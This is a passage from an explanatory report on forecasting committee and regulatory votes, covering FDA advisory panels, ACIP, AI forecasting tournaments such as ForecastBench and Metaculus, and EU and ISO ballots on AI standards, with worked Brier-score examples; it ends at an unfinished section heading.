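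*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that on heart device panels between 1997 and 2005, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, under both voting methods. This third result points away from copying, which should pull late voters toward the majority. But the study includes only votes that had a minority, so it leaves out any meeting where the last holdouts joined the majority.

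A forecaster who estimated the chance of a unanimous vote from the years before 2007 would have greatly overestimated it for the years afterward. The 26 percent found here is also well below the 39 percent that Canen and Iaryczower found for a similar period. Much of the difference probably comes from which panels each study counts, because their figure includes the pediatric committee and questions about FDA policy. The larger drug committees in their data were unanimous between 21 and 30 percent of the time.

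### What a forecaster can read beforehand

According to *About FDA Scientific Advisory Committee Meetings*, the FDA normally posts two briefing packages, one from the company and one from FDA staff, two business days before a meeting. These are the panel's equivalent of Supreme Court briefs, and a language model could read them in minutes. One test would be to give a model both packages on the day they appear, ask for the probability of a favorable vote, and compare its Brier score with that of a forecast based only on the committee's base rate of favorable votes.

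The staff's view is useful evidence of how a panel will vote, but not a reliable predictor. In July 2026, a panel supported Replimune's melanoma drug despite persistent concerns from FDA scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). A week earlier, the pharmacy compounding committee had voted to let specialty pharmacies prepare two peptides, BPC-157 and KPV, although government scientists warned that nobody had shown them to be safe or effective (Associated Press, 2026, *FDA panel narrowly backs unapproved peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr*). The vote was 8–6 with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, calls it highly unusual for the committee to go against the staff. The committee votes yes 92 percent of the time, probably mostly because it agrees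 with the FDA, since its questions tend to start from an FDA proposal. If so, the base rate also favored a vote against the peptides.

Forecasters also have to read the voting question carefully, because a "yes" can be bad news for the company. Some panels vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and others on whether the FDA should delay approval. Daval and colleagues list the effect of wording on votes as a topic for future research. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* examines how often members of the cancer panel described a yes-or-no vote as hard. The voting record does not distinguish members who hesitated before voting yes from those who had no doubts.

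A panel's membership gives some clues about who will dissent. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that the people most likely to vote against the majority were experienced panelists, talkative ones, and those who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians. Members agreed more often on panels with more biostatisticians. A forecaster can look up panelists' experience and training before a meeting, but not how much they will talk. An older thesis, *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making*, compares a computational model of device panels with past votes, but its purpose is to explain how panels work rather than to forecast particular meetings.

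Machine-learning models of drug approval predict whether a drug will reach the market rather than how a panel will vote. Most drugs now reach the market without a panel, so even a very accurate model would have been tested mainly on decisions that involved no vote. Its output could still help predict panel votes, since the quality of the trials affects both the panel and the agency.

Share prices are closer, at least for small companies with one important product. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10 the day before a panel, and investors think they would be worth $14 after a favorable vote and $4 after an unfavorable one. Then

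chance of a favorable vote = (10 − 4) / (14 − 4) = 60 percent.

Unlike the old interest rate in the Fed funds calculation, the $14 and $4 share prices aren't published. If the shares would fall only to $7 after an unfavorable vote, the same $10 price implies a 43 percent chance of a favorable one. The $14 and $4 also depend on what investors expect the FDA to do after the vote, so the current price combines forecasts of the vote and of the FDA's decision, which need to be kept separate. For a company as large as AstraZeneca, one panel hardly moves the share price.

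### Fewer meetings and new members

Panels now vote on so few new drugs that a forecaster with a real advantage would need years to prove it. If a system predicted 78 percent of new-drug votes correctly and always predicting "yes" was right 68 percent of the time, it would take about 70 votes for the difference to reach two standard errors. Panels voted on 26 new drugs in 2012 but only eight in 2021. At the 2021 rate, 70 votes would take almost nine years.

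The share of approved drugs that went to a panel fell steeply between 2010 and 2021 because panels met less often. The meetings they held did not become less likely to include a vote. Fourteen meetings in 2011 involved no vote on a regulatory action, compared with one in 2021. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, suggested that not every meeting needed a vote, but the Federation of American Scientists cites a survey of more than 400 current and former panelists in which 95 percent wanted to keep votes on the benefits and risks of products.

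In July 2025, advisers voted 10–1 that the evidence didn't support Rexulti for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the FDA rejected that use in September. The next panel on a drug application didn't meet until April 30, 2026, nine months after the vote. Regulatory consultants quoted in McKenzie's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* blame the gap on unstable leadership and stricter limits on experts with industry ties, among other things. The FDA's drug center had had five heads in 16 months. Commissioner Marty Makary had also begun convening separate "expert panels" on subjects such as antidepressants in pregnancy. Worst Pills, Best Pills objects that FDA leaders handpick the members and that these panels bypass the usual committee process.

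Panels have met more often since. Apart from the peptides, these votes on products made the news in 2026:

| Date | Product | Panel's vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | Camizestrant, breast cancer | Against, 6–3 |
| April 30 | Truqap, prostate cancer | In favor, 7–1 |
| June 18 | Moderna's flu vaccine | In favor, unanimous |
| July 29 | Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Against |
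| July 30 | Replimune's melanoma drug | In favor |
| September | Grail's blood test for many cancers | In favor |

The Capricor result comes from *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026), and the Grail result from *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing* (Kelly, 2026). Always predicting "yes" would have been right on four of the six votes, about as often as the older record suggests, but six votes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 95 percent.

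The products also seem to differ from the earlier ones. The FDA had refused to review Moderna's vaccine earlier in the year, as Alvarado notes, and had twice rejected Replimune's drug. If the agency now uses panels partly to reconsider its own refusals, votes from 2010 to 2021 may be a poor basis for predicting new ones. The panels on April 30 also had only nine and eight voters, so one or two people could change the result more easily than on a panel of 13.

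The sharpest break with past votes came on a panel outside the FDA, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members and appointed his own. That December, the new committee voted 8–3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby, advice that dated back to 1991. A forecaster who relied on the committee's past support for the shot would have confidently predicted the wrong result. Profiles of the old members would not have helped either, because none of them had a vote.

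A committee's base rate is usually still useful after one or two new members join. If every member is replaced, the past votes were cast by different people, so the new members' public statements and who chose them are better evidence. The American Public Health Association and its partners are challenging the new Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) in court, according to the association's *APHA lawsuit against Trump administration vaccine schedule, reconstituted ACIP gains steam*.

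In 2026 ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, didn't have enough members to hold a valid vote, according to CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum*, so a forecaster also had to estimate the chance that a vote would take place. Stobbe (2026) reports in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the CDC's vaccine recommendations had come to a halt by September, although the FDA had just approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults.

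## Scored forecasts of regulation and AI policy

In forecasting tournaments, language models predict new laws, agency decisions and court rulings, along with elections, share prices and sports. These tournaments improve on most of the committee studies because nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, and because expert human forecasters also take part. But the organizers rarely score policy questions separately.

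### Asking before the answer exists

The largest regular test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and described by Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024). Every two weeks the organizers release 1,000 questions, and each team has 24 hours to submit its system's probabilities. Dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent, come from templates filled in with public statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Questions about laws and regulators are almost always market questions, because the datasets cover things like conflict, economic statistics and share prices.

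The outcome can't leak into a forecast made before the event, even if the model's published training cutoff is only an estimate or later fine-tuning has added newer information.

Other people's forecasts can still reach the model, though. Market prices are public, so a program that copied them would score as well as the market. The Fed simulation that had access to futures prices has the same problem. ForecastBench also scores unresolved market questions provisionally against the previous day's crowd forecast, which rewards agreement with the crowd.

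The forecasting site Metaculus guards against copying in its own contest, FutureEval. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Wilson (2026) explains that ten paid experts, called Pros, had three days to answer each question in private. The AI systems, called bots, answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the comparison by their scores on questions the Pros hadn't been asked, so luck on the shared questions couldn't affect which bots were picked.

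### Level with the experts in 2026

In ForecastBench's first round, in 2024, the best models did about as well as the median of ordinary people and clearly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. The superforecasters still led by 0.017, which puts them at about 0.085.

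By July 2026 the superforecasters' lead had nearly disappeared. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

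The human data in this comparison are weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and did not answer any of the questions given to the latest models, so the institute compares them by adjusting for the difficulty of each set of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

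The superforecasters' score has also moved without them. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the Brier score on market questions at roughly 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. ForecastBench now publishes a Brier Index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and an uninformed guess earns 50. The index is

100 × (1 − √Brier score),

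and in August it stood at 75.6 for the superforecasters on market questions, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.060. They had made no new forecasts in between. Presumably more questions had resolved, or the adjustment for difficulty had changed. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by then, so a few surprises could move the score a good deal. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026 but doesn't appear to have published the results.

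Metaculus has fresher human forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(*b* / *p*),

where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros gave to what actually happened. The season averages come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column translates them into a typical yes-or-no question, which is only a rough guide because the contest also includes numeric and multiple-choice questions.

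| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the right answer when the Pros gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the choice of bots matters as much as the choice of players did in FantasySCOTUS.

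Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the summer contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

### Politics, economics and an egg recall

None of these organizers appears to have published a separate 2026 score for questions about laws, regulators and courts. The most detailed breakdown by subject is older. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, giving them short summaries of news articles published before each question closed. These are the Brier scores of six of the models on the main set of 334 questions:

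| Model | Politics and governance (112 questions) | Economics and finance (82) | All subjects (334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.120 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.128 | 0.174 | 0.154 |
| o4-mini | 0.138 | 0.167 | 0.159 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4o | 0.169 | 0.195 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.274 |

Eleven of the twelve models did better on politics than on economics, and ten of the twelve did so on the other 130 questions. Lu suggests that economic questions are harder for models because the questions often divide a figure such as inflation into narrow bands. But the models all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their results were independent. For o3, the best of them, the gap of 0.015 between the two subjects is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.026.

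The scores are also hard to interpret without the base rate for each subject, which Lu doesn't report. If 80 percent of the politics questions resolved "no", giving every question a 20 percent chance of "yes" would have scored 0.16, and o3's 0.120 would show skill. If 90 percent resolved "no", giving every question a 10 percent chance of "yes" would have scored 0.09, which is better than o3's score.

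Much of this category has little to do with regulation. It includes questions on when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and how voters rated them. One question about a regulator appears under health instead. It was whether the US Department of Agriculture would close a recall of mislabeled egg products before October 1, 2024. With two weeks left, o3 gave a probability of 80 percent and GPT-4o-mini gave 30 percent. The department closed the recall in time, so the models' squared errors were 0.04 and 0.49.

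o3 reached its number by starting from a base rate, that 85 percent of similar recalls close within three months, and adjusting it slightly for the details of the case. Starting from a base rate was sensible, but o3 cited no source for the 85 percent and may have invented it. GPT-4o-mini instead reasoned that officials had become more cautious about food safety. Arguments of this kind seem relevant to almost any regulatory question but provide little information about timing.

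Lu compares the experts' median Brier score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's average, 0.1352, and concludes that the experts did far better. A median doesn't reflect how bad the worst misses were. The experts' average was 0.157 on the 157 questions they answered, which is worse than o3's. They may still have been better than o3, since they answered a different mix of questions, but these numbers aren't enough to tell.

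A newer study, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), also finds no clear advantage on politics. It tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without news or search. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate, which gives them skill scores of 11 to 15 percent. On the politics questions, of which there were at most 64, three of the four did slightly better than their own overall scores and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse.

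In this backtest, Li and colleagues treated questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward as new to every model. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's training text ran until January 2026, so it could have included some of the results.

### When "no" is nearly always right

Most proposed laws and rules don't take effect by any given date. A bill has to survive committees, votes in two chambers and a possible veto, and an agency can nearly always take longer. Suppose, to invent a case, that an agency has a 3 percent chance each month of finishing a rule. The chance that it finishes within six months is

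1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17 percent,

and within two years it is about 52 percent. A question with a six-month deadline therefore favors "no" even if the rule is more likely than not to arrive eventually.

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) asks language models for the probability that each of 99 bills will pass. In one version, eight agents first discuss the bill for three rounds. The prompt includes the historical US enactment rate of 2.5 percent (14 of 558 bills). This is a sensible precaution, because the models in the workers' compensation study did badly without a base rate.

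The table applies four invented forecasters to those 558 bills:

| Forecast | Accuracy | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for every bill | 97.5% | 0.0251 | −3% |
| 2.5% for every bill | 97.5% | 0.0245 | 0 |
| 10% for every bill | 97.5% | 0.0301 | −23% |
| 25% for 40 bills, ten of which pass, and 1% for the rest | 97.5% | 0.0206 | 16% |

The last forecaster usefully narrowed the bills to a list of 40 that included ten of the 14 that became law. This doesn't raise its accuracy, because none of its forecasts is above 50 percent, and it improves its Brier score by only 0.004. The forecaster who gives every bill a 2.5 percent chance doesn't need to read any of them, yet its Brier score is about a quarter of Grok's 0.102 on ForecastBench.

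In forecasting contests generally, questions also resolve "no" more often than "yes", but by a smaller margin. In the spring 2026 FutureEval contest, 67 percent of yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Metaculus's standard prompt for its own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

Predicting "no change" doesn't always mean answering "no", however. One of the contest's questions was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, and the answer was yes. If the designation was already in force when the question opened, predicting "no change" meant answering "yes". Similarly, the EU's AI Act set start dates for its duties, so a forecaster who assumed no change would have expected them to start on time and missed the decision to delay some of them.

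The best base rate also depends on how far a proposal has got. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, had passed both chambers when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California governors sign most of the bills that reach them, so a 2.5 percent chance of enactment would have been far too low by then, even though the bill failed. Another problem is that forecasts of an outcome don't measure whether the forecaster expected the right margin. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Somebody who expected the ban to fail narrowly would have got the same credit for forecasting "no ban" as somebody who expected it to lose by a wide margin.

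Policymakers often want to know what a bill would do if it passed. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They are harder to score because if the bill fails, nobody finds out what it would have done.

### What people predicted for 2025

The most relevant human record on AI policy is a set of published predictions without probabilities. The Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S* graded 141 predictions by 68 people and judged 78 correct (55 percent), 42 partly correct and 21 wrong. The laboratory, at Mexico's Universidad Panamericana, doesn't name the graders on its scorecard.

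Vagueness is the usual problem with such forecasts, since a prediction like "regulators will pay more attention to AI" can hardly fail. The laboratory graded each prediction out of ten for accuracy and out of five for specificity, with averages of 6.4 and 3.1. It describes its overall score of 6.1 as accuracy times specificity, but multiplying the averages, with five counting as fully specific, would give about four. It probably averaged the accuracy grades and gave specific predictions more weight. If so, the overall score is lower than the plain accuracy average because the more specific predictions tended to be less accurate.

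Predictions about AI regulation scored highest of the ten categories, at 7.4. Predictions about courts scored second lowest, at 5.2, ahead of only copyright, at 4.7, and copyright in 2025 depended heavily on lawsuits. The ranking is rough because each category had only about 14 predictions on average, so two bad misses could lower a score by a full point.

The regulation score owes a good deal to easy calls. The laboratory singles out three kinds of prediction as especially accurate:

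| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Congress would not act on AI | It did not |
| President Biden's executive order on AI would be revoked | President Trump revoked it |
| States would be active in regulating AI | By the laboratory's count, 47 states had deepfake laws |

The first is the "no change" forecast. The second was a Republican campaign promise, which Trump kept on his first day in office, and the third continued an existing trend. Someone could have made all three predictions correctly without unusual insight into AI policy. The people making these predictions also chose their own subjects, whereas tournament forecasters have to answer whatever the organizers ask, so the 55 percent can't be compared with any model's score.

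## Which AI decisions resemble a recorded committee vote

Supreme Court justices and Fed officials serve for years and vote many times, so forecasters have long records to learn from. The justices and officials also answer the same question each time, such as whether to affirm or reverse. Anyone can read the briefs or the economic data beforehand. The Fed's decision dates are known in advance, and the court rules by early summer. FDA panels are harder to forecast because most members vote only a few times. The federal vaccine committee's record lost most of its value for forecasting when one official replaced all its members.

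Bodies that make decisions about AI rarely offer a long record, stable members, a fixed question, public papers and a known date all at once. These are six of them:

| Body | What it takes to decide | Individual votes public? | Comparable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals courts | Majority of the panel, usually three judges in the US | Yes | A handful on any one AI question |
| California's privacy agency | Majority of a five-member board | Yes | Three main votes on automated decisions |
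| European AI standards committee | 55% of countries voting, with 65% of their population | No | 18 published documents, 35 in development |
| International AI standards committee | Two-thirds of participating countries' votes, with at most a quarter of all votes against | No | 44 published, 48 in development |
| EU member-state committees | 55% of member states, with 65% of the EU's population | Totals only | Many, but few on AI |
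| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No country objects | No vote takes place | A few agreed texts |

The counts for the two standards committees come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg's government issued in July.

### Appeals courts and a privacy board

Appeals courts are the closest match to the bodies that researchers have studied, but their reversal rates differ. The Supreme Court picks its cases and usually reverses. US federal appeals courts have to hear almost any appeal that a losing party properly brings, and they reverse only about one in ten, so the naive forecast for a case about AI there is "affirm".

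On some AI questions the record is short but one-sided. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has spent years asking courts to recognize his AI systems as inventors or authors. He lost at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022, the UK Supreme Court in 2023 and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in 2025. All three rulings were unanimous, and in March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the last of these cases. Under the formula that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo used for small counts, the chance of another defeat is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent. A reader of the opinions would estimate higher, because the judges relied on laws written with human inventors and authors in mind.

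Those rulings are little help in predicting how a court will answer a different question, such as whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books. The judges will usually be different too, because courts assign panels more or less at random. These courts also have no end-of-term deadline, so a ruling can take from weeks to more than a year.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's five-member board votes by name in public meetings, with the agenda and draft rules posted beforehand. In March 2024 it voted 3–2 to advance draft rules on automated decisions, which cover the use of software to make important choices about people, such as whom to hire. It voted 4–1 in November 2024 to begin the formal rulemaking and adopted the rules unanimously in July 2025. Some seats changed hands in between, but the rules also became much narrower. Someone who predicted in March 2024 that the board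 would eventually adopt rules on automated decisions would have been right, though the final rules covered fewer systems than the March draft.

### How European countries vote on an AI standard

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves the technical detail to standards. Two associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman that once it has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard automatically counts as complying with the matching part of the law.

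CEN-CENELEC (2026) sets out how a draft becomes a standard. Experts write the draft in working groups, and the committee's chair, after seeking consensus, decides when it is ready for a vote. National bodies then have 12 weeks to comment and vote, in a stage called the enquiry. If they approve the draft and the committee accepts no technical changes, the committee can publish it straight away. Otherwise the committee prepares a final text for an eight-week formal vote, so a draft that national bodies reject at the enquiry can still become a standard.

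Each country has one vote. Under CEN's rule, a draft needs the support of 55 percent of the countries voting, and those countries must have 65 percent of the population of all the countries that voted. Abstentions don't count. CENELEC has different thresholds, but the reported result of JTC 21's first AI Act ballot refers to the population test, which is CEN's. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* adds a second count of only some members' votes, those of the Blue-type Members, which decides the outcome if the two counts disagree.

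The population test gives large countries something like the role of a swing justice. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so those three could block a draft that every other EU country supported. A forecaster would want to know how each has voted before, but the public can't see a country-by-country record.

The other papers are also hard to get. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. JTC 21's participants share the minutes and attendance list among themselves, according to the European Ombudsman. The Commission told a campaign group that its digital department doesn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and holds no documents showing which organizations the experts belong to, although seven of its officials can attend as non-voting observers. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance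 transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, calls for more openness.

### ISO ballots, EU committees and the UN

The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has a longer record. Countries usually vote on a standard at several stages, from the proposal to the final text, so the committee's 92 published and unfinished documents imply well over a hundred ballots. In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, listed the closing dates of several ballots. For example, voting on guidance for human oversight of AI would close on February 19, and voting on a method for testing the robustness of neural networks would close on April 27. SC 42 had also just approved a new project on evaluating large language models.

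A forecaster can't tell from a ballot's closing date when the standard will be published. The guidance on human oversight was still in development in July, five months after its ballot was due to close. It may have passed, because a committee still has to deal with the comments on a draft that passes.

Many of the detailed rules that put EU laws into effect, known as implementing acts, go to a vote in a committee of officials from the member states. In March 2025, the Commission used this procedure to adopt the rules for a scientific panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act. The voting thresholds are similar to CEN's, but the percentages are of all 27 states, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Commission chairs the committee but has no vote, and it can amend its draft until the vote. If there is no qualified majority for or against the draft, the Commission can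 often adopt it anyway. Negative opinions are very rare, so always predicting approval is very hard to beat.

A public register gives the totals for these committee votes but not each country's position. The Council, where the same governments vote on the laws themselves, does publish each country's position. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the June 29 vote on amending the AI Act. Forecasters could use such records to estimate how governments lean, though ministers may well judge things differently from the officials on a technical committee.

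The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the furthest from a recorded vote, because they work by consensus under a treaty with more than 120 member countries. Suppose each of 125 countries had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a text. The chance that none objected would be

0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 28 percent,

while a majority vote on the same text would be practically certain to pass. Real objections aren't independent, and negotiators keep rewriting a text until the last country can accept it. In 2023, for example, the countries told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement but left open whether it would be legally binding. A forecaster may find it fairly easy to predict that a meeting will agree on something, and much harder to predict how strong the text will be.

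The UN General Assembly holds recorded votes on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Predicting that the resolution would pass took no skill, and the resolution didn't require any country to give up weapons.

### Votes that wait until they can be won

In most of these bodies, somebody chooses when to hold the vote. A chair who expects to lose can postpone it, bargain with opponents or change the text, and will usually call the vote only once a majority seems safe. California's board moved from 3–2 to unanimity as its rules got narrower, which fits this pattern. CEN-CENELEC's rules require the chair to look for consensus before sending a draft to a ballot.

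This selection differs from the Supreme Court's. The justices choose which disputes to hear, but they nearly always decide the ones they hear by early July, whether or not they agree. A standards committee whose members disagree can leave a draft unfinished for years, so the votes it does hold are easy to predict. It is harder to predict when a vote will take place and what text the committee will vote on.

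Selection also distorts the record. A published catalog contains only standards that won their final vote, so an approval rate estimated from it would be 100 percent. It omits the drafts that committees abandoned, split up or never finished.

A better test would use the results of all ballots, but neither CEN-CENELEC nor ISO appears to publish an overall approval rate. ETUC's February newsletter reports six results on AI documents from the two committees. Five were approvals: a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, two documents on language processing, a framework for certification schemes and the new project on language models. The sixth was a defeat, but the same draft later won its formal vote, which makes six successes in seven ballots. This fits the idea that committees mostly call votes they expect to win. However, seven ballots are consistent with a true approval rate anywhere from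 about 40 percent to nearly 100 percent, and these seven were not all held at the same stage or under the same voting rules.

### The AI Act's first ballot failed

The defeat is more informative than the approvals because it came on the first of the AI Act's standards to reach a ballot. The draft, prEN 18286, specifies the quality management system companies need under the Act. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments. The draft failed because too few countries voted for it and those countries represented too little of the population. If CEN's thresholds applied, more than 45 percent of the countries that voted were against it, so opposition from a few large countries can't fully explain the defeat. A forecaster who had given the draft a 95 percent chance of approval would have had a squared error of 0.90.

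Time pressure may explain why the chair's usual caution didn't prevent this. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to finish the key AI standards by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, the committee could skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard.

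That second measure gave national bodies a good reason to vote no. Normally, a country that wants changes can vote yes at the enquiry, submit comments and still reject the final text if the committee ignores them. If a yes vote might send the draft straight to publication, voting no becomes the surest way to get changes into the current version. The announcement names prEN 18286 as the next draft to go to enquiry but doesn't explicitly state that the measure applied to it. The countries' reasons aren't public either, so this is only a plausible explanation.

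The experts met in London for five days in March to discuss disputed responses to the comments. The revised text then went to a formal vote, which closed on June 11, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) confirms that the standard passed, though the lost ballot had delayed it by several months.

A betting contract on whether Europe would "adopt" its first AI Act standard by the end of June would have needed to define which step counted as adoption. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology rules, dates the adoption to July 12, a month after the vote closed, and the Commission didn't cite the standard in the Official Journal until October 14.

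### Late drafts and changing texts

The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. JTC 21 was still developing them in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), and in October of that year CEN-CENELEC was aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission had allowed about two, so this base rate would have cast doubt on the first deadline from the start. The quality management standard took about three years, which was faster than average but more than a year late.

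Other drafts have also been delayed. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft's enquiry was due to start on August 27, 2025, but started on May 7, 2026, more than eight months late. The working group finished its risk management draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for review. German public comment on that draft didn't begin until September 11, 2026, and ran until November 11, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

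A forecaster could work out, without knowing any country's views, that the last draft could meet its end-of-2026 target only if the committee skipped the formal vote. A formal vote takes eight weeks, so even one that started the day German comments closed would have run into January 2027.

JTC 21 has tried to make its dates more reliable. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments, but adds that the dates are subject to regular updates.

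The texts change too. In February 2026, the first part of a draft on trustworthy AI covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and the second covered accuracy and robustness. By July, the first part covered only logging, and transparency and human oversight had become the second and third parts. A February forecast of whether "part 1" would pass was therefore about a document that no longer existed in July.

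The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, delaying its full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). One argument for the delay was the shortage of standards. The later deadline reduces the pressure on the committee, so a forecaster can't assume that an approaching date will force a vote.

### A worked example: 40 percent times 95 percent

Suppose, to invent a case, that a draft has a 40 percent chance of reaching its final ballot by a deadline and a 95 percent chance of passing if it does. The chance that the standard wins approval by the deadline is

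0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38,

or 38 percent. The table shows what happens when a forecaster revises one of the two numbers:

| Chance of reaching the ballot in time | Chance of passing | Chance of approval by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 40% | 95% | 38% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 60% | 95% | 57% |

Raising the chance of passing from 95 to 100 percent adds only two percentage points to the answer, while changing the chance of a timely ballot by 20 points in either direction moves it by 19.

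Brier scores show the difference more sharply. A forecaster who says 38 percent for many such drafts will score 0.38 × 0.62, or about 0.236. Now give that forecaster perfect knowledge of how each vote would go, but no new information about timing. The forecast becomes 0 for the 5 percent of drafts that would lose and 40 percent for the rest, and the score improves to

0.95 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.228,

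a skill score of about 3 percent. Perfect knowledge of the timing, with no new information about the vote, gives 0 for the late drafts and 95 percent for the others. The score is then

0.40 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.019,

a skill score of about 92 percent.

A 95 percent chance of passing may seem too high after the first ballot failed. If the chance is 70 percent, knowing the vote perfectly gives a skill score of about 17 percent, and knowing the timing perfectly gives about 58 percent. Predicting the vote is then more useful than at 95 percent, where it was nearly worthless, but timing still matters more.

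The calculation also treats the two chances as independent, but in practice they affect each other. A committee in a hurry is more likely to hold its ballot on time and more likely to lose it. A defeat at the enquiry then delays the final vote, as it did for the quality management standard, so a forecaster who predicted that defeat would also have predicted the date better.

Once the Supreme Court has heard argument in a case, the chance that it will decide the case is close to 100 percent, and nearly all the uncertainty is about how the justices will vote. Methods that predict those votes well could add very little to a forecast of when an AI standard will arrive, because much of the uncertainty there may be about whether and when a vote happens.

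### What language models could read instead

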